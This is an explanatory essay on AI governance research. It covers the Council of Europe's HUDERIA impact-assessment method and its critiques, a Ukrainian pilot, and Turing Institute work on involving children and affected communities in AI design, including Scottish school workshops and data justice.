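An assurance case has a goal, claims about the system or project that support the goal, and evidence for each claim. The clinic's goal might be safety. One claim could be that the software recognises emergencies as reliably in older patients as in younger ones, and the evidence would be test results for both groups. The team must also ask whether its claims together are enough to establish the goal, because good results for older patients are little evidence of how well the software works for callers who speak poor English.

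The proposal gives an example of evidence that fails to support a claim. A developer says that stakeholders approved a design and offers an engagement report as proof, but the developer had only posted them the plans, allowed a week for objections and counted silence as approval. Regulators, buyers and affected people can find such weaknesses only when they can see how each claim connects to its evidence. An assurance case shows that connection, which the process logs in the Turing workbooks don't do on their own.

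### What the Council of Europe adopted

CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, adopted a shorter and looser method on 28 November 2024. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) credits the Turing with the original proposal. "HUDERIA" now names the whole method, and the first stage is Context-Based Risk Analysis (COBRA).

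The Committee of Ministers approved the general methodology in February 2025 and the practical COBRA resources on 25 February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's overview, *HUDERIA*. The resources are lists of risk factors, areas of concern and sensitive sectors. The April 2026 edition of the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* does not yet include the resources for stakeholder engagement, but lists them for adoption later that year.

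| | 2021 proposal | Adopted HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | Fixed formula and thresholds | Users choose their own method, with or without numbers |
| Likelihood | Part of the first score, then secondary at most | Counts at every stage, including the order of responses |
| Reversibility | Considered in the impact assessment | Considered from the first stage |
| Engagement | Required, with its depth depending on the risk | Optional |
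| Fourth part | Assurance case | Mitigation plan |
| Legal status | Proposal designed to support a binding treaty | Non-binding guidance |

The 2021 proposal already included a mitigation plan in its impact assessment. The Council of Europe made the plan one of four separate parts and left out the assurance case. Users may change the order of the parts or use only some of them.

The Council of Europe allowed this freedom because it wanted a method that would suit different countries and organisations and work alongside other frameworks, such as the EU's AI Act. Dropping the RIN also removes its false precision. But two teams could now follow the guidance and still reach different risk levels for the same software. With a formula, even a crude one, an outsider can redo the calculation and find a mistake.

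The adopted text gives prominence to "zero questions" about whether to build or deploy the system at all. They include whether existing tools would solve the problem better, whether the data are good enough and whether the organisation has the resources to control the risks. The clinic might conclude that another receptionist would be safer. These questions are probably the most useful part for a small organisation, because answering them could make the rest of the assessment unnecessary.

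Binding duties come from the Council of Europe's AI treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Countries that join must meet its minimum requirements for managing risks and impacts, but they may use all of HUDERIA, part of it or another method to do so. The treaty was not yet in force when David Leslie and Sofia Klymchuk, an adviser to a Ukrainian deputy minister, described its progress after August 2025 in *From Treaty to Practice*.

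### Could the assessment become a performance?

In a public consultation on the planned AI framework, 81% of respondents chose impact assessment as a governance mechanism, more than chose audits or certification. The research institute Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) also supported the method, but in a paper sent to CAHAI in November 2021, *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights*, they warned that it could become "performative, weakened, or ineffective". ECNL also used the phrase "human rights washing" in *Recommendations for incorporating human rights into AI impact assessments* (2021), its page about the paper.

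Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law considered a developer accountable when it had to explain itself to someone who could question it, judge it and impose consequences. An impact assessment produces a document, but no one has to change anything because of it. A company could carry one out in bad faith to justify a decision it had already made. They argued that if the company can also choose how to evaluate itself, many harms will go unchecked. They wanted legislation to make the assessment mandatory in certain contexts, with penalties for failing to comply. They also wanted affected communities to have a central role, including in deciding whether to deploy a system.

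The adopted HUDERIA includes repeated review, which addresses the demand for assessment before, during and after deployment. It also recognises that some systems are incompatible with human rights and should not go ahead. But it falls short on the main points. The method is voluntary, and the project team may choose its own way of measuring risk and decide not to involve affected people. The team is asked to publish its findings only "where appropriate". The Council of Europe provides no outside body that could reject a bad assessment.

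Under the guidance, a government could still fill these gaps by making the method compulsory in its own law and giving a regulator the power to enforce it. Until one does, the warning applies to the adopted method at least as much as to the 2021 proposal. That proposal also left enforcement to others, but it called for teams to defend their claims before regulators and the public.

### The Ukrainian pilot

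Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation tried the method on real products in 2024 and 2025. The pilot opened with a national webinar in September 2024, two months before the Council of Europe committee formally adopted the methodology. According to Leslie and Klymchuk, the products were:

- a platform for analysing video;
- assistive technology for people dealing with autism or recovering from trauma;
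- a career-planning tool;
- a fitness app that uses computer vision;
- software that fills in doctors' reports;
- a platform for analysing publicly available intelligence.

Each company worked through the process with a mentor with legal expertise. The participants also asked for an introduction to human rights, and the organisers gave them one. In their feedback, they asked for basic training in human rights, a tool for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act at the same time, and more concrete examples of how severe a harm would be for different groups.

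The request for examples matters to the method because even companies with a mentor found it hard to grade severity, and a company without one would probably find it harder. A formula such as the RIN would not have helped much, because it also starts from someone's judgement that a harm is "serious" or "critical". Worked examples for each sector would be more useful.

Institutions seem to want to use HUDERIA. In June 2025 the Council of Europe opened a HUDERIA Academy to train officials, developers and people who buy AI systems. Its first participants came from four continents, and the organisers held a separate session for companies. In August the ministry added HUDERIA to the services of its AI Sandbox, a programme for testing AI products.

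It is unclear whether the assessment protects anyone. Leslie and Klymchuk call the pilot successful, but Leslie led the work on the original proposal and Klymchuk advises the government that ran it. They do not report how many harms the companies found, whether any company changed or abandoned a product, or what the people using the autism and trauma tools thought of the process. An independent evaluator could answer many of these questions by comparing each product before and after its assessment and interviewing the people the product affects.

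## Giving children and affected communities a say in AI

The Turing team doesn't want affected people to appear only at the end, as judges of a finished product. In its work on children's rights and data justice, it argues for involving them while designers can still change the system. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI affects many people who have no part in designing it.
2. Those people know things about their own lives that the designers don't.
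3. They have a right to be heard on decisions that affect them.
4. They should therefore help to shape the AI.

Aitken and Briggs give the example of the 2020 exam grades. When the pandemic prevented exams, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted. The algorithm moved each school's grades towards its past results, but gave more weight to teachers' predictions where classes were small, as they often are in private schools. A strong pupil at a state school with weak past results could therefore lose a grade that an equally strong pupil in a small private class would keep. After protests and legal action, pupils received the grades their teachers had predicted.

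Students could respond to Ofqual's public consultation in April 2020, but the grades were still unfair. Participation can mean anything from answering a survey to holding a veto, and much of the disagreement about it is over how much influence participants should have.

### The right to be heard

Children's right to a say has a legal basis in the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 12 requires states to let any child who can form a view express it freely in all matters affecting the child, and to give that view "due weight" according to the child's age and maturity. Article 13 adds freedom of expression, including the freedom to seek and receive information. Every country except the United States has ratified the treaty, according to *AI, Children's Rights, & Wellbeing* (Mahomed, Aitken and colleagues, 2023). Scotland has written it into domestic law, effective July 2024.

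Article 12 gives children the right to be heard, but adults don't have to do what they ask. If pupils testing reading software for a state school complain that it keeps giving them books that are too easy, the school can still buy it, but only after taking the complaint seriously. Adults must also treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration under Article 3. The two duties can conflict, for example when children want a game designed to keep them spending.

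The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child directly binds only states. In 2021 the UN committee that monitors it asked governments to ensure that digital companies engage with children when developing products. The committee's interpretation of the treaty is authoritative, but a company that ignores it breaks no law unless its own government has passed one requiring such engagement.

### Why lessons about AI are not enough

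Aitken and Briggs want children to be a "critical public" that can hold AI systems and their developers to account, both now and when they grow up. This goes beyond the usual reason for teaching children about AI, which is to prepare them for jobs. If children who learn to train an image classifier also learn to ask whose pictures went into it and what happens to people it misclassifies, they can object to how others use it.

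Aitken and Briggs take from earlier research three reasons why an organisation might engage with children. A normative reason is that it is the right thing to do. An instrumental reason is that it benefits the organisation, for instance by winning customers' trust. A substantive reason is that it leads to better results for children and society. They favour the substantive reason and warn that a purely instrumental one can produce lip service. For example, if children told a toy company that they disliked a doll with a microphone, a company that cared only about trust might rewrite its advertisements, while one that wanted a better doll might remove the microphone.

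Aitken and Briggs propose letting children lead conversations about AI. They suggest that adults begin by asking what children know about AI, what they want to know and what worries them, without assuming the answers. The conversation doesn't require much technical knowledge, because children's experience of their own lives is a form of expertise. In child-centred AI, as they describe it, children take part meaningfully at every stage of a system's life.

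They go further and argue that an AI system that affects or could affect children cannot be called ethical unless its design reflects children's experiences and perspectives. Taken literally, this is too strong. Almost any public system could affect a child, including software that schedules hospital porters, and some children, such as babies, are too young to give their views. A more workable rule would match the amount of engagement to the stakes, as the Turing's formal engagement process does, and rely on existing research where the effect on children is slight.

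### What public bodies found hard

UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, had already tried to turn children's rights into instructions for people who make or buy AI. It consulted almost 250 children in five countries, according to UN News' *Digital Child's Play*. The resulting draft, *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020), set out nine requirements. Eight organisations tried it out in 2021 (Pauwels, *How to design AI for children*, 2021). One pilot, led by Honda's research institute in Japan and the European Union's Joint Research Centre, asked pupils in Japan and Uganda how they understood fairness in a companion robot.

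Between June and August 2021, the Turing team held 14 hour-long interviews with adults from UK public bodies in fields such as health, education and regulation. In *Is the public sector ready for child-centred AI?*, Briggs, Aitken and Leslie report that the interviewees thought the public understood little about data, and found data protection rules unclear in practice. So many organisations were drafting guidance on children and AI that staff didn't know which to follow. They wanted UNICEF's guidance to be more specific to each sector and easier to act on.

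They also wanted to involve children but didn't know how. Aitken and Briggs quote one who told the team that there were plenty of ways to prove children's inclusion without the children "actually being informed of what's going on". This is a serious problem for any checklist, because a public body could meet the requirement by including children who don't understand what they are taking part in.

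Fourteen interviews can reveal problems but can't show how common they are. Officials who agree to spend an hour discussing children's rights are probably also more interested in the subject than most. Briggs and colleagues acknowledge the larger problem that they had heard only "one side of the story".

### Thirteen frameworks compared

The complaint about too much guidance led to a study of the guidance itself. Mahomed and colleagues, with Briggs as the last of five authors, compared 13 frameworks that international organisations had published in English between January 2018 and June 2023. They marked every passage that dealt with a given theme, such as children's rights or the risks to children, and calculated its share of the document. After several rounds, the coders agreed on 86% of their decisions. The main gaps were these:

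- All 13 frameworks mentioned children's rights, but fewer than half devoted more than 50% of their text to them.
- Only six mentioned a child rights impact assessment, which examines how a decision or product may affect children's rights.
- About half drew on direct work with children. They gave little detail of how they had done it and no guidance on how others could do it well.
- Only three explicitly mentioned children under two.
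- Most dwelt on risks more than benefits, although the children whom some of them consulted were largely enthusiastic about technology.

So the officials who didn't know how to involve children would not have found the answer in any of the 13.

The comparison also offers some of the best evidence that children know things adults miss. In a consultation by the 5Rights Foundation and Western Sydney University, children complained that they couldn't get digital services in their first language. Most of the frameworks discussed discrimination in terms of race, gender and disability, and few gave much attention to language, though an adult expert could have thought of it too.

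The percentages measure how much of a document covers a subject, not how well it does so. A 100-page framework with ten excellent pages on children's rights would score 10%, while a vague two-page note entirely about children's rights would score 100%. The calculation also included blank space and references. Five of the 13 documents came from UNICEF or its research office, so a count such as "six out of 13" represents fewer independent organisations than it seems to.

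### Four schools in Scotland

In Scotland, the Turing team partnered with Children's Parliament, a children's-rights organisation, and the Scottish AI Alliance, which helps deliver the country's AI strategy. Between September 2022 and March 2023, they worked with 87 children aged 7 to 11 at schools in Edinburgh, Glasgow, Stirling and Shetland. Briggs was one of four Turing researchers who signed the institute's reflections in Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and AI* (2023).

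Each school began with a day of workshops, which covered children's rights first and then AI. Wright, Aitken and Wong explain in *Exploring Children's Rights in AI* that conversations with children about technology usually start with the technology, and that starting with rights leads to very different conversations. Thirteen children then served as Investigators, who met online for six 90-minute sessions and brought their classmates' views. Between sessions, the whole classes worked through five sets of activities.

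Only 11 of the 78 children who answered the first survey were confident that they knew what AI was and what it did in their lives. One asked whether the school bell was AI. But they learned quickly. In one activity, they acted as an AI system that chose playground equipment using data they had collected. A ten-year-old in Stirling noticed that the system kept favouring older children because more of them used the playground, and that younger children had no way to object.

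As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose older children make 60 of every 100 visits, so the system gives them six of the ten new pieces of equipment. Some younger children then find less to do and stay away. Older children now make 70 of every 100 visits and get seven of the next ten pieces. This is the same kind of feedback loop as in the primer's predictive policing example, and the child described it without using technical terms.

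The children also thought a system making decisions about them needed up-to-date information, because data from when they were little no longer described them. They worried about companies that tempt children to spend money. They were hopeful about AI that plants trees or keeps people safe, and wary of decisions nobody could reverse.

Consulting 87 children in four schools can't establish what most Scottish children think, but it can reveal problems that some of them face. If a difficulty affects 5% of children, a random group of 87 has about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. For a random group of 13, the chance is about 49%, so including the Investigators' classmates mattered. The 87 children weren't a random group, however. All of them attended mainstream schools, so children in special schools or taught at home were left out. A later Children's Parliament survey of 1,269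 children across Scotland about AI and education gives better evidence of how common a view is.

Adults also chose the questions. The Turing supplied a list of ten, although Aitken and Briggs advise letting children lead. The team also taught the classes about biased data, so the children's concern about bias may partly come from that lesson. The children had more control in the second stage, when they helped revise the themes, dropping "the future of AI" as too broad and splitting education into learning about AI and using it in class.

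### Did anything change?

The second stage, from April 2023 to March 2024, involved 93 children, most of whom had taken part in the first. Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and AI* (2024) describes a workshop in which the Stirling class met doctors and researchers who were planning an AI system to help diagnose seizures in infants. The researchers wanted to know how children felt about using videos of children as training data.

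Most of the class thought that children should be asked for consent. They preferred researchers to use avatars, or the moving "skeletons" that the software extracts from a video, instead of the real footage. One child pointed out that children might be ashamed of an illness or of part of their body. Designers can store the skeleton and delete the video if the system works equally well without it. Afterwards, one researcher described the children as "happy to share their data" if it would improve systems that help others. That is true of some children, but it leaves out the conditions that most of them set, and it shows how easily adults can simplify children's views when reporting them.

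The second stage ended with 12 calls to action. The children wanted limits on the data that companies collect about them, AI in the curriculum, and AI that supports teachers without replacing them. Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I* (2026) gives the results:

| Area | What happened |
|---|---|
| Schools | A framework for teaching about AI in Scottish schools made children's rights a founding principle. Judy Robertson, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who worked on it, credits the project |
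| Government guidance | By early 2026 the Scottish Government was close to publishing guidance for teachers on AI that draws on the children's views |
| Teachers | Schools and others downloaded items from a six-lesson teaching pack 4,722 times in six months |
| Medical research | Researchers in Glasgow began setting up a group of children and parents to advise on several studies |
| Research abroad | An Australian research centre planned to repeat the project in 2026 |
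| A permanent say for children | Not achieved. The partners had intended to set up a lasting way for children to take part in AI policy, but spent the third and last stage on learning materials instead |

These are real effects, mostly on education and research. Children's Parliament ran the project and collected the testimonials, so the account is probably favourable, but Robertson's statement is specific and comes from someone who worked on the framework. The 2026 report doesn't name any AI product that a developer withdrew or redesigned because of the children's input. A Scottish official wrote that the government "fully supports" the calls to action, but this statement commits the government to very little.

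Children's Parliament openly acknowledges this problem, which it blames on adult-centred decision-making and a reluctance to commit to formal routes into policy. It asks for a permanent body with long-term funding and an institution responsible for it. Such a body would do more than another round of workshops to address the criticism that children are consulted without being given power, but somebody would still have to give the body a power that officials couldn't ignore.

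It would also cost money. The first stage alone took staff to Shetland, lasted half a year and ended with a three-day residential trip. Even the productive day with the doctors depended on months of earlier learning. Wright and colleagues report the Turing researchers' view that the difficulties of engaging children are "not insurmountable" and can be overcome with creativity, openness and plenty of art materials. This is useful to officials who don't know how to talk to children, but it doesn't help those without a budget. A small council could use the published findings and the teaching pack for routine systems, and save workshops for the systems that affect children most.

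### Later work on children and generative AI

Most of this research took place before children commonly used chatbots. According to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute calls for more focus on how children use AI*, a later Turing study found that 22% of children aged 8 to 12 used generative AI, and that about 40% of those users did creative tasks with it. It is unclear whether Briggs worked on the study.

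UNICEF updated its guidance in 2025. Its *AI for children* lists Aitken among the expert advisers but not Briggs, though she may have contributed in some other way. Her documented work was on the 2021 pilot, which informed the second version of the guidance.

### Data justice

Children are one of many groups who are affected by AI without being consulted about it. The Turing team addressed this wider problem in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), a project for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body set up by governments. Leslie led the project, and Briggs was a co-author. Data justice is the study of how collecting and using data distributes power, benefit and harm among people and communities. Much of the earlier research came from Europe and North America, and the project aimed to broaden it.

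Twelve partner organisations in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania took part, including the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, Internet Bolivia, and the Digital Natives Academy in New Zealand. The Turing team drafted guides for policymakers, developers and affected communities. The partners discussed the drafts with people in their own countries and reported back.

The guides rest on six concepts, which the team calls pillars. The Scottish children's playground system is a convenient test of them:

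| Concept | What it would mean for the playground |
|---|---|
| Power | Who decides what the system should aim for, and can younger children challenge the result? |
| Equity | Should the council use visit counts at all, when the present playground already keeps some children away? |
| Access | Who will be able to use the new equipment, including disabled children? |
| Identity | Do the labels "older" and "younger" hide differences that matter to the children? |
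| Participation | Do children help to set the goal, or only supply the data? |
| Knowledge | Does a seven-year-old's reason for staying away count as evidence alongside the visit counts? |

Checking the system's predictions against the visit counts would miss the problem, just as an audit against police records would in the policing example. Asking about equity would reveal the fault in the counts, which omit every child who never comes. The council would have to ask those children to find out why they stay away.

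A council can use the concepts to work out what to ask, but not to decide what to do when the answers conflict. For example, if the budget covers either a climbing frame that most children want or a swing that a few disabled children need, all six concepts are relevant, but none of them determines which to buy.

In discussing participation, the team warns against forms of involvement that leave existing power unchanged. The project was itself partly open to this criticism. Its partners received drafts that already contained the six concepts, so they were correcting a framework that others had designed. It is unclear how much of the final text they changed. The council could heed the warning by letting a panel of pupils send a playground plan back once, and by publishing its reasons if it then overruled them.
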